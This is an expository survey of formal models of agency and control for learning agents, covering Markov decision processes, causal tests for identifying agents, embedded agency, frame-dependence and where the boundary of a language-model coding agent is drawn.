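# Formal models of agency and control for learning agents

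## The parts of a formal model of an agent

A formal model of agency is a mathematical description of a system that takes in observations and produces actions. Reinforcement learning, in which a machine learning system uses a numerical score to improve its behaviour, relies on such models, as do control theory and parts of the philosophy of action. The models make different assumptions about the world, but nearly all divide it into an agent and an environment. The *agent* maps what it has observed so far to actions. The *environment* is everything in the model that receives those actions and returns observations. The older engineering terms for agent, environment and action are controller, plant and control signal (Sutton and Barto, 2018, *Reinforcement Learning*, chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*).

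A thermostat reads the temperature of a room and switches a heater on or off. A mouse in a small maze sees and smells the square it stands on, and steps left or right. A game-playing neural network takes in the position on a board and outputs a move. The network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. AlphaGo combined such networks with a search through possible continuations, and in March 2016 it beat the Go professional Lee Sedol four games to one, a match recounted in *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026).

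An agent and its environment interact through an *interface*, which *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines as a pair of finite sets, the possible actions and the possible observations, each with at least two members. A device with only one possible action has nothing to choose. The *history* is the sequence of actions and observations exchanged so far, such as the thermostat's: on, 17 degrees, on, 18 degrees, on, 19 degrees. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or a probability for each action, from what it has observed. The thermostat's policy is a single short rule, heater on below 19 degrees and off otherwise, while the network's is encoded across all its weights. The modeller chooses the boundary between agent and environment, which need not be an animal's skin or a machine's casing.

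### Markov decision processes

The most common model of the exchange is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, build it from four components:

- a set of states, S;
- a set of actions, A;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a), the immediate reward to expect from action a in state s.

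The agent sees the state at every step. The next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. This is the Markov property, which *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that matters for the future. Air temperature alone is a poor state for the thermostat's room, because a radiator keeps giving off heat after the heater has stopped. If the state also includes the radiator's temperature, the property approximately holds. In Go, the stones on the board are almost enough, but one rule forbids a player from immediately recreating the previous position, so the state must also include some information about the past.

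Rewards define the task, so small changes to them matter. In the textbook's examples, a chess player gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, and a maze runner gets −1 for every step until it escapes. If the maze runner instead got +1 on escape and 0 otherwise, its total would be the same after ten steps as after ten thousand, so the reward wouldn't favor a faster escape. A chess player that earned points for captures might take pieces and lose the game.

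Since some runs never end, the usual quantity to maximise is the *expected discounted reward*. With a discount factor γ of at least 0 and below 1, the return from the present moment is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

and the best policy is the one that makes G largest on average. At γ = 0.9, a piece of cheese worth 1 counts for 1 if the mouse reaches it on the next step and for 0.81 if it takes three. A reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10, where the undiscounted sum would be infinite. There is a second way to read the formula, which Kaelbling and colleagues point out: the expected value of G equals that of the plain sum of rewards in a run that stops after each step with probability 1 − γ.

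A real mouse seldom knows exactly where it is. A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) keeps the four components and adds a set of observations and an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation after a given action and resulting state. The agent no longer sees the state, but it can work from a *belief state*, which gives the probability of each state given everything the agent has done and observed.

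Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of four squares, numbered here from west to east. A mouse is looking for cheese, which is on square 3; the other three squares look alike. Each step takes the mouse in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise, but a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. The mouse is equally likely to start on square 1, 2 or 4. It steps east and finds no cheese. The step alone gives the four squares probabilities of 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3. The absence of cheese rules out square 3, and dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.667, gives 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second step east, again without cheese, the probability of square 4 rises to 0.736. The mouse is most likely against the east wall and should turn round. A belief state computed this way contains all the information in the history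 about the present state, so the agent can drop the history and treat its beliefs as the states of an ordinary MDP.

### Models built on the whole history

A more general model uses histories instead of states. Abel and colleagues define an agent as any function from histories that end in an observation to probabilities over actions, and an environment as any function from histories that end in an action to probabilities over observations. In *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, Ortega (2010) writes the same pair as P(aₜ | past) and Q(oₜ | past, aₜ), where aₜ and oₜ are the action and observation at time t. Multiplying these terms in order gives the probability of any full sequence of actions and observations. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a framework in which rewards can also depend on the whole history.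 The MDP is the special case in which only the latest state and action matter.

The agent and its environment now have the same formal structure, so swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. The thermostat's room, for example, becomes an agent whose actions are temperatures. Ortega accordingly calls the environment of an autonomous system an autonomous system too. The definition also admits a device that ignores its input, so it is too broad to identify by itself which real systems deserve to be called agents. In practice, a history also gets longer with every step and never recurs, so an agent cannot learn from repeated visits to the same situation unless it treats some histories as alike.

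### Causes and bits

In a house with a working thermostat, the heater runs when the room is cold, so someone who only watched might conclude that heaters cool rooms. If they held the switch on by hand, they would see the room warm up.

Causal models distinguish these two cases. A *causal graph* has a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another where the second depends directly on the first. An *intervention* sets a variable, or the rule governing it, from outside to see what else changes. Holding the switch removes the arrow from temperature to heater but leaves the heater's effect on the temperature.

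*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares on ice. It chooses left or right and ends up on the chosen side with probability 0.75; otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The graph has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. An experimenter could intervene on a value by carrying the mouse to the left square in a single trial, or on a rule by changing the cheese's probability of being on the right from 0.9 to 0.1 in every trial from then on. The rule change would make left the better choice, and the mouse could learn this from experience.

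Information theory provides a measure of how strongly two variables are related. *Entropy* is the uncertainty of a variable in bits, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over its possible values and p is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to predict. *Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another. Suppose a fair coin lands out of sight and a friend calls out the result, wrongly one time in ten. The call reduces the uncertainty about the coin from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information between the call and the coin is 0.53 bits. If the friend were wrong half the time, it would be zero. By the same calculation, if the mouse on the ice picks its side with a fair coin, the mutual information between its choice and its final position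 is only 0.19 bits.

Mutual information is symmetric. Two screens that show the same coin toss share one bit, though neither affects the other. To use bits as a measure of effect, we also need to know which variable responds to which, and we can test this by intervening on them.

### Learning, training and frozen policies

*Learning* is change in an agent's policy or internal state caused by its experience, as when a mouse runs a maze faster on its tenth day than on its first. *Training* is a process, usually set up by others, that adjusts a system's parameters based on its performance. For example, engineers may have a network play many games while an algorithm adjusts its weights to make moves that led to wins more likely. When training stops, the result is a *frozen policy*, one whose parameters no longer change. A frozen policy still reacts to what it observes, but if it keeps no record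 of past games, losing them will not change how it plays the next one.

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, but designers who had known about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues point out that the process of training a policy would respond to such a change, but the policy it produces generally does not.

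How much counts as learning also depends on what the modeller includes in the agent. A robot may run its own training algorithm and update its weights as it acts. A history-based model still represents this robot as one fixed function, because the map from histories to actions already covers what it will do after any experience. The robot's learning appears in the model as later actions that depend on earlier observations. This dependence can help even when the agent sees the full state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) observes that past transitions help to identify an environment whose workings the agent does not know.

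An agent built on a language model can adapt while its weights stay frozen. A language model is a network that continues text, and the agent acts by writing commands, queries or code. What it writes depends on its weights and its *context*, the input text, which can include a record of earlier attempts. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) writes the policy in episode t as π_θ(· | q, Cₜ), where θ stands for the weights, q for the task description and Cₜ for the record of past attempts and their rewards. θ stays fixed while Cₜ grows, so the policy changes from one attempt to the next. Any improvement under fixed weights must therefore come from the context, as *Reward Is Enough* (2025) argues.

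Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, measured the size of the effect. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, 109 tasks in four settings: repairing one code library, operating a suite of apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory and correcting queries to one database. The tasks in each setting arrived one after another, and only attempts made before the model had any experience of a task counted towards its score, so any gain had to come from earlier tasks. With frozen weights and no memory, the model succeeded in 28.8% of attempts on average. Adding a record of its past successes to its context raised this to 49.4%. Reinforcement learning on the weights without that record gave 37.0%, and combining the two gave 51.6%. The record helped much more in the laboratory, where success rose from 15.6% to 53.2%, than on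 the database, where it rose only from 28.5% to 32.7% and the model increasingly submitted answers without running a query first.

It is less clear what kind of learning this is. Under the same rule for filling the context, keeping only successful attempts gave 49.4%, while keeping the best attempt of every round, even a failed one, gave 43.5%. That looks at least as much like copying what worked as like learning from reward, and the subtitle of *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* places this kind of adaptation closer to learning from examples than to reinforcement learning. Clearing the context restores the original policy.

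### Three senses of control

In control theory, to control a system is to keep it within a chosen set of states, which is called *control as regulation*. Ortega describes the field as treating purposeful behaviour as reducing the error between the current state and a goal state. Zhu sets out a classical example, the linear quadratic regulator, which adds a penalty for squared deviations from the target to a penalty for the effort of acting. If the system has linear dynamics, the best action is the current deviation multiplied by a fixed number, or by a fixed matrix when there are several variables.

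*Control as influence* is the extent to which different actions lead to different outcomes, whether or not anyone wants those outcomes. Abel and colleagues give the example that a car with a full tank has more of this kind of control than a car with an empty one. Empowerment measures it in bits, as the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into its later observations.

Philosophers of action often use "control" in a different sense, *control as ownership*, which requires that the mechanism producing an action be the agent's own. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues that an agent can acquire ownership only by learning. Räz describes a small program that must block an attacker who announces each move with an arrow. At first the program moves at random, and rewards then strengthen the links between arrows and correct moves. A second program,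 with the correct links built in, blocks every attack from the first round. But its designers settled every move in advance, and Räz denies it even a rudimentary form of agency.

The hard-wired thermostat has control in two of these senses and arguably lacks it in the third. It regulates, because it keeps the room near 19 degrees, and it has influence, because its two actions lead to different temperatures. On Räz's account it does not own its rule, because an engineer chose the rule and experience cannot change it. If a coin toss replaced the rule, the thermostat would still have influence but would no longer regulate. If the wire to the heater were cut, it would do neither, but ownership of the rule would not change. Räz concedes that the meaning of control is contentious. Behaviour alone will not settle it, because a program that learned to block the attacker and then stopped learning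 makes much the same moves as the one with the answers built in.

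## Choosing where the agent ends and its environment begins

To say how much influence a thermostat has, we must first decide what counts as the thermostat. It could be the switch, the switch and its temperature sensor, or the whole heating system, including the person who sets the dial. The formal definition of an agent fits all of these, because any boundary that signals cross in both directions yields a set of actions and a set of observations. The definition also doesn't determine which side of the boundary is the agent, since agent and environment have the same formal structure.

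Reinforcement learning researchers often treat a pre-processing step as part of the environment in one version of a problem and part of the agent in another. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that the value of the best policy then depends on the version. Suppose a thermostat's sensor rounds to whole degrees, and at every step the room is equally likely to be at 18.6 or 19.4 degrees. The heater should be on at 18.6 and off at 19.4, and each correct setting earns a reward of 1. Both temperatures read as 19, and the thermostat leaves the heater off at that reading, so it is right half the time. If the sensor belongs to the environment, no policy can average more than 0.5 per step, and the thermostat's *regret*, its shortfall from the best possible performance, is zero. If the sensor belongs to the agent, the observations are exact temperatures,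 the best policy earns 1 per step, and the same thermostat has a regret of 0.5 per step.

Guarantees about learning algorithms have a similar weakness, because the same proof can give different bounds for two equivalent versions of a problem. Jiang addresses this with a new analysis of fitted Q-iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly refits its estimates of the return from each action. The assumptions and the guarantee in this analysis do not depend on where the boundary between agent and environment is drawn.

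### The missing model of an agent

The MDP and its variants are the standard models of an environment in reinforcement learning. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that the field has no comparable model of an agent, and calls this imbalance the environment spotlight. A popular algorithm such as Q-learning, which learns to estimate the return from each action in each state, might be offered as a model of an agent, but it is only one design, whereas the MDP describes a broad family of problems.

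Theorems also show that every MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state, and known methods can compute it. In results like this, the agent is little more than a means of delivering the solution. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan argue that, as a result, researchers struggle to define precisely the difference between agents that use a model of their environment and agents that do not, or to study an agent's boundary and limited resources in general terms.

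The complaint is somewhat overstated. Models built on the whole history define an agent in general terms, and *Three Dogmas* itself acknowledges that recent proposals agree on many aspects. But a function from histories to actions has no internal parts and no limits on memory or computation, so little follows from it without further assumptions.

### Four properties, each relative to a frame

Even a richer model would leave open which real systems it applies to. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this question has no answer until someone fixes a *reference frame*. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and take their four conditions for it largely from *Defining Agency*, by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. The system must be an individual separate from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have goals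 or norms, and adapt its actions to pursue them. A reference frame is a set of four commitments, one for each condition.

An individual agent needs a boundary between itself and its environment. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can be part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on the activity. In a robot that runs on a neural network, the agent could be the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers, with the earlier layers treated as part of the environment that supplies the observations.

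Causal models can make precise the judgement that a bird is the source of its wingbeats but a wall hit by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. The verdict depends on which variables the modeller includes, as Kenton and colleagues say of their own test for agents. For example, a graph that contains only the temperature and the heater does not explain a thermostat's threshold, but adding the engineer's choice of threshold to the graph traces the thermostat's rule to the engineer.

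Goals are even harder to identify. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves as if that were its goal, and a rock behaves as if its goal were to roll downhill. Describing goals as rewards does not help, because a reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and is therefore consistent with anything a system does. To exclude such empty goals, an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

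A thermostat changes its output when the room cools. This makes it adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the rule it follows counts.

Abel and colleagues argue informally, without a mathematical definition of a frame or a proof. Their argument is stronger for some properties than for others. Moving the boundary changes measurable quantities such as regret, but the examples about goals and adaptation mainly show that these words, like most, need definitions before anyone can apply them.

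### Whether the choice is arbitrary

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* describes the choice of reference point as arbitrary, but suggests choosing frames by how well they predict or explain a system's behaviour. This would be a formal version of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we should treat some systems as agents because it is useful. Treating a chess program as if it wanted to win helps us predict its moves, while treating a rock as if it wanted to roll adds nothing to an explanation based on gravity. The paper leaves open which principles for selecting frames are defensible.

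Speed is also relative to a frame, but exact rules convert a passenger's speed relative to the train into their speed relative to the track, so speed isn't a matter of taste. Agency has no such rules yet. Jiang's guarantee is a step toward them because it holds wherever the boundary falls, but it covers only one algorithm.

Living cells are the hard case for frame-dependence. A cell builds its membrane from materials it takes in, and without the membrane it falls apart. Barandiaran and colleagues define agency as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself. On this account, the cell's own chemistry produces its boundary, and what sustains the cell determines what is good or bad for it, regardless of the observer. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) extends the account from protocells, simple precursors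 of living cells, to human autonomy.

A defender of frame-dependence could reply that treating survival as the relevant norm is itself a commitment. For cells this reply is weak, since what keeps a cell alive does not depend on what an observer calls a norm. The objection to frame-dependence has less force for machines, since a thermostat does not build its own casing and a cold room does not harm it. Someone has to choose the boundary of a thermostat or a neural network, and should be able to justify the choice.

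### Agents that are part of their world

A modeller who can choose the boundary may still be wrong to treat it as sharp. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold every possible game in his mind. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same parts, and her decision is also a fact about it.

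Alexei stands for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical ideal of a reinforcement learning agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives more weight to shorter programs, rules out programs that conflict with its observations, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could carry out the full calculation, so AIXI is computationally more powerful than any environment it considers.

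In the standard model, the environment affects the agent only through observations. A mouse that eats drugged cheese violates this assumption, because the drug changes how the mouse chooses its next step.

Size causes a different problem. A learner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and gives some hypothesis an initial weight of 1/8 will predict at most 3 bits worse in total than that hypothesis, whatever happens. Stronger guarantees usually require the true environment to be among the hypotheses. But MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* explains that a detailed model of an embedded agent's environment would have to include a model of the agent as big as the agent itself. Demski and Garrabrant warn that when the true environment is not among the hypotheses, the agent's beliefs can oscillate forever and it may fail to identify what causes what.

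It also becomes unclear what it means to choose. Suppose Emmy can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the $10. She then assigns zero probability to taking the $5, so the usual formula for the expected value of taking it divides zero by zero.

An agent that reasons by proof can do worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that searches for proofs about how much it would get by taking each bill, and takes the $5 if it can prove that this is better. Given enough time, it proves that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing, so it takes the $5. The statement it proves is true only because the program never takes the $10, since in logic an if-then statement is true whenever its condition is false. The proof exists because of Löb's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove about their own proofs.

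Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed the separation between agent and environment in two steps. First, the agent only proposes its next policy, and the environment returns the policy it will actually have. Then the environment takes over the agent's computing as well. The value of the policies so far becomes

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) [γₜ u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)],

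where the sum runs over every possible next policy πₜ, ρ is the probability that the environment produces it, u scores the sequence and γₜ is the weight of the present step. Separate actions and observations no longer appear. The designer chooses only the first program, up to a maximum length, and after that the boundary may blur or disappear.

This model allows for anything that might happen to an embedded agent, but gives little guidance on what a good agent would do. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. Demski and Garrabrant object that the model relies on a designer who thinks about the universe from outside.

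*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* keeps actions and observations but makes the agent uncertain about itself. Its agents hold beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent's own policy, and they predict their own actions as well as their observations. This changes how two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent defects if it treats its choice as independent of the other player's, whereas an agent that predicts itself cooperates because it expects its copy to make the same choice.

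If such an agent gives the true universe some probability from the start, its predictions converge on the truth. To meet this condition for a wide range of universes, the framework uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of oracle-based versions of AIXI but note that these versions still assume unlimited computing power. They also studied a version without the oracle, in which AIXI treats its own actions as part of the sequence it must predict. If an adversary picks the actions, this version can fail to learn an environment that repeats each action back. Nobody knows whether the agent's own choices would lead to this failure.

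Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) start instead from the agent's limited size in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. Their example of an environment is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells that can simulate any computer. Each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent is a finite part of such an environment, with places for input, output and internal state. They prove that if nothing outside the internal state except the input affects that state over some number of steps, the agent's environment is a POMDP. The standard model is therefore a special case of theirs.

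Lewandowski and colleagues also show that an agent in this setting does worse if it stops learning, but the result depends on the agent's objective, which they call *interactivity*. This is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour, minus the length of the shortest program that does so given its past. They prove the result for an approximation of interactivity based on prediction errors. An agent with a different objective, such as a thermostat that only has to keep a room at 19 degrees, may lose nothing by never learning. Unlike the self-predicting agents, which understand themselves but need unlimited computing, the agents in this model are small enough to fit inside their world and need not understand themselves.

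### Grading agency by what a system may change

An embedded agent's limits need not be permanent. In the model of *Artificial Agency Program* (2026), an agent may be able to change its own capacity for sensing, acting and computing. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, grade systems by powers of this kind. They use control in the sense of regulation, and define agency as authority to change parts of the controller while it is running. There are five levels, each of which includes the powers of the levels below it:

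1. The system changes nothing about its design. A hard-wired thermostat is an example.
2. It changes its parameters or memory, like a thermostat that adjusts its threshold after finding that the radiator stays warm.
3. It selects among given strategies or tools. A robot might switch from simple feedback to a route planner when it expects a large error.
4. It rearranges its workflow, for instance by inserting a component that estimates the robot's position before the planner runs.
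5. It revises its objective or generates new designs, within limits that its designers set in advance.

Eslami and Yu distinguish agency from *autonomy*, the ability to operate without outside intervention under a fixed design. A hard-wired thermostat that runs unattended for years is fully autonomous but has no agency. A system can also have agency without autonomy. *Agentic Vehicles for Human-Centered Mobility* (2025) describes systems that shape their own goals and strategies but rely on outside help to carry them out. By contrast, *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls an agent autonomous only if nobody retains authority over its behaviour, so a self-driving car is not autonomous if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip.

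More authority makes regulation harder. Two strategies may each be stable, yet switching between them too often can push the system away from its target. Eslami and Yu prove that the system will settle if

γ > Lθρ + L_dη + βτ̄ + ln ν_σ/τ_σ + ln ν_c/τ_c.

Here γ measures how quickly the system returns to its target when its design stays fixed. The terms on the right are deductions for adapting parameters, revising the design, delays, switching strategies and rearranging the workflow. In the last two, ν bounds how far one change can set the system back, and τ is the average time between changes. In a simulation with two strategies and no adaptation or delay, the formula required at least 1.30 seconds between switches, and the system became unstable below about 1.2 seconds. If the deduction for adaptation had been half of γ, the required time would have doubled to 2.60 seconds.

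The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary, and Eslami and Yu concede that its constants may be hard to estimate when the controller includes a language model. A system's level also depends on where its boundary is drawn. If an engineer retunes a thermostat every month, the thermostat alone is at level 1, while the thermostat and the engineer together are at level 2 or higher.

### One language-model agent, three boundaries

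A coding assistant that repairs failing tests in a company's software might consist of a language model with frozen weights and a *harness*, the software that runs the model's commands, stores its notes and selects the text for its context. We can draw the agent's boundary around the weights alone, around the weights with their memory and tools, or around the whole process that trained them.

| What is inside the boundary | Actions | Observations | Learning |
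|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | The next piece of text | Everything in the context, including notes, test results and the model's own earlier text | None while the weights are frozen |
| The weights, memory and tools | Changes to the company's files, requests to run tests, messages to the programmer | The programmer's request, the contents of the files, the test results | Changes to the notes that affect later behaviour |
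| The whole training process | Attempts at training tasks and, at the end, the released weights | The tasks, the results of each attempt and the scores | Adjustments to the weights |

Suppose the company renames the command that runs its tests. The model will probably keep writing the old command unless its context mentions the new one. As *Phronix* (2026) explains, a model retains between calls only what the surrounding software puts back into its prompt. If a note with the new name appears there, the model may use it, but this is the same policy responding to a different observation.

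If the agent includes its memory, the assistant can learn. It gets an error, finds the new name, writes it down and uses it the next day. The gain that Mirtaheri and colleagues measured from a record of past successes also counts as learning under this definition, but if the agent is only the weights, the gain is the effect of better observations. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) favours the wider boundary, on the grounds that agency arises from the coupling of the model with the systems around it.

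Papers differ on whether tools belong to the agent or to its environment. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines an agent as a model plus its harness, and counts file systems and browsers as part of the harness. In *Harness as a Language* (2026), the only tools are those in the test environment. Editing a file is therefore an event inside the agent under the first definition and an action on the environment under the second. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) finds no single definition of a harness in the literature.

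With the boundary drawn here, an agent can perform better without having learned. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) examines why changes in guidance and control can improve an agent whose underlying model stays fixed. Developers who make those changes have redesigned the agent, but the assistant has learned if it builds a new tool during one task and keeps it for the next.

If the new command appeared in the training tasks, attempts that used the old name would fail, and repeated adjustments to the model would make the new name more likely until the model wrote it without a note. Because the training process adapts when the effects of its actions change, it can pass the causal test of Kenton and colleagues even where the frozen policy it produces fails. The engineers who choose the tasks and the scoring are still outside the boundary, though a modeller could include them too.

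Which boundary to use depends on the question. We need to include the assistant's notes to predict whether it will repeat yesterday's mistake, and its training to work out how a different scoring rule would have changed it. A company that says its model does not learn after release may be right about the weights, but the assistant may still learn from its notes.

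## Testing by intervention whether a system is an agent

Once a modeller has fixed a system's boundary, an experiment can help to decide whether the system is an agent. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not meet the definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

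The test concerns control in the sense of influence. A firm and a rock both influence what happens around them, and the test identifies the systems that use their influence for the sake of the results it brings.

### Rules as variables

In the causal graph of the mouse on the ice, the mouse's choice, D, affects its position, X, which affects whether it gets the cheese, U. This graph does not show why the mouse chooses as it does, so Kenton and colleagues add a *mechanism variable* for each of the three, representing how that variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism of X is p, the probability that the mouse ends up on the side it chose. The mechanism of U is q, the probability that the cheese is on the right. The mechanism of D is the mouse's policy. The expanded graph is called a *mechanised causal graph*.

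Causal models usually treat such rules as independent of one another. For example, the physical law that links air temperature to altitude is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one. But a mouse's policy depends on where the cheese usually is, because the mouse learns this and acts on it. The mechanised graph therefore has an arrow from the mechanism of U to the mechanism of D, even though D comes before U in every trial. The mouse learns the rules from earlier trials, so the arrow does not imply backward causation.

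To look for such an arrow, an experimenter makes a lasting change to a rule, waits for the mouse's behaviour to settle, and records its policy. The probability of getting the cheese is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) if the mouse goes right, and one minus that if it goes left.

| Rules in force | Success going right | Success going left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (p = 0.75, q = 0.9) | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
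| Cheese moved (p = 0.75, q = 0.1) | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Slip reversed (p = 0.25, q = 0.9) | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Both changed (p = 0.25, q = 0.1) | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

A mouse that adapts perfectly will switch sides after either change, so the graph gets an arrow from each rule to the mouse's policy. But the change has to be large enough to make the other side the better choice. If the experimenter lowered q only to 0.6, going right would still succeed 55% of the time, and even this mouse would keep going right.

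### Telling the goal from the means

The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, but presumably it cares about its position only because of the cheese. The experimenter can check this by cutting position off from its effects, letting a coin toss decide whether the mouse gets cheese wherever it ends up. Both choices then succeed half the time however slippery the ice is, so the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice, which shows that its position was only a means to the cheese. A mouse that liked the right-hand square for its own sake would keep adapting.

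Getting the cheese has no further effects in this model, so there are no later effects to cut off, and the mouse still responds when the cheese is moved. That makes the cheese a candidate for the goal. In a second check, the experimenter tosses a coin to decide which side to carry the mouse to, regardless of which way it tried to go. The mouse's choice no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, so a mouse that was choosing for the sake of the cheese should stop responding to changes in q.

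The second check rules out systems that merely react. For example, a frozen network might take the cheese's position as input and always step towards it. If the modeller leaves this input out of the graph and the cheese is moved to the left, the network will seem to adapt because it goes left more often. But it would step towards the cheese just as often if its steps had no effect, so it fails the check.

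An arrow between mechanisms that passes both checks is a *terminal edge*. The variable at its receiving end is a decision, and the variable at its source is a goal, or utility. In the mouse's graph, the only terminal edge runs from the mechanism of U to the mechanism of D.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses a similar thought experiment to define intention, with reinforcement learning systems and language agents in mind. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good if it were also guaranteed to bring about that outcome. For example, a gardener who waters her plants to make them grow would not water them if they were certain to grow anyway. This definition covers means as well as final goals, so the mouse can intend to reach the right-hand square in order to get the cheese.

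### From experiments to a list of agents

Kenton and colleagues turn these checks into two algorithms. The first takes each ordered pair of variables, holds all the others fixed by intervention, varies the first variable in the pair and draws an arrow to the second if the second changes. The mouse's graph has six variables, including mechanisms, and so 30 ordered pairs. The first algorithm then tests whether each arrow between mechanisms is terminal. The second algorithm labels the decisions and goals, and counts each group connected by terminal arrows as one agent. A third algorithm works in reverse, deriving the arrows between mechanisms from a graph of decisions and goals.

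The search can be very slow. One difference establishes an arrow, but to rule an arrow out, the first algorithm must try every setting of the other variables. With 20 variables of two values each, the other 18 have 262,144 settings to try for every pair. Kenton and colleagues note that faster methods of causal discovery exist, and a modeller can also use fewer, coarser variables.

Using coarser variables may change which agents the algorithms find. An *actor-critic* system is a reinforcement learning system with a critic that predicts the reward of each action and an actor that takes the action with the highest predicted reward. If the experimenter changes how the world responds to actions but holds the critic's rule fixed, the actor behaves as before. If the critic's rule is free to change, the critic adapts, because its predictions would otherwise be wrong. The algorithms therefore find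 two agents, an actor that seeks high predicted reward and a critic that seeks accurate predictions. When the model contains only actions, states and rewards, they find a single agent that seeks reward.

Which variable is labelled the decision can also depend on which variables the modeller includes. In another example from Kenton and colleagues, a blueprint determines how a thermometer is built, and the thermometer determines whether the reading is correct. When the model includes all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the goal. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. This makes sense if "thermometer" stands for someone's choice of which thermometer to make, though it is odd if it stands for the instrument itself.

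### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms recover the true decisions, goals and agents under five assumptions:

1. Each agent's decisions and goals form one connected group, with at least one of each, and no two agents share a goal.
2. After any change to the rules, every agent makes the best choice in every situation, given what the other agents do.
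3. When several policies are equally good, an agent always picks among them in the same fixed order.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms that receive terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

The proof's main construction uses most of these assumptions. It starts with a decision between two options, 0 and 1, and a chain of effects leading from that decision to one of the agent's goals. By the fifth assumption, the experimenter can make each variable in the chain copy the one before it, so that the agent reaches its goal exactly when it chooses 1. By the second assumption, it chooses 1. The experimenter then inverts the last rule in the chain, and the agent switches to 0, which reveals the arrow. If the experimenter then cuts the decision off from its effects, both options become equally good, and by the third assumption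 the agent has no reason to switch.

Kenton and colleagues consider the first assumption the most restrictive. The second looks at least as demanding for real systems, since no animal or trained network makes the best choice in every situation. The theorem gives no guarantee for systems that adapt slowly, partially or badly.

Under four weaker conditions, the algorithms will still find a decision, but they may also mistake other variables for decisions. The model must contain the goal or a step on the way to it, and that variable must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter must be able to make changes that alter the best policy, and the agent must be able to respond to them.

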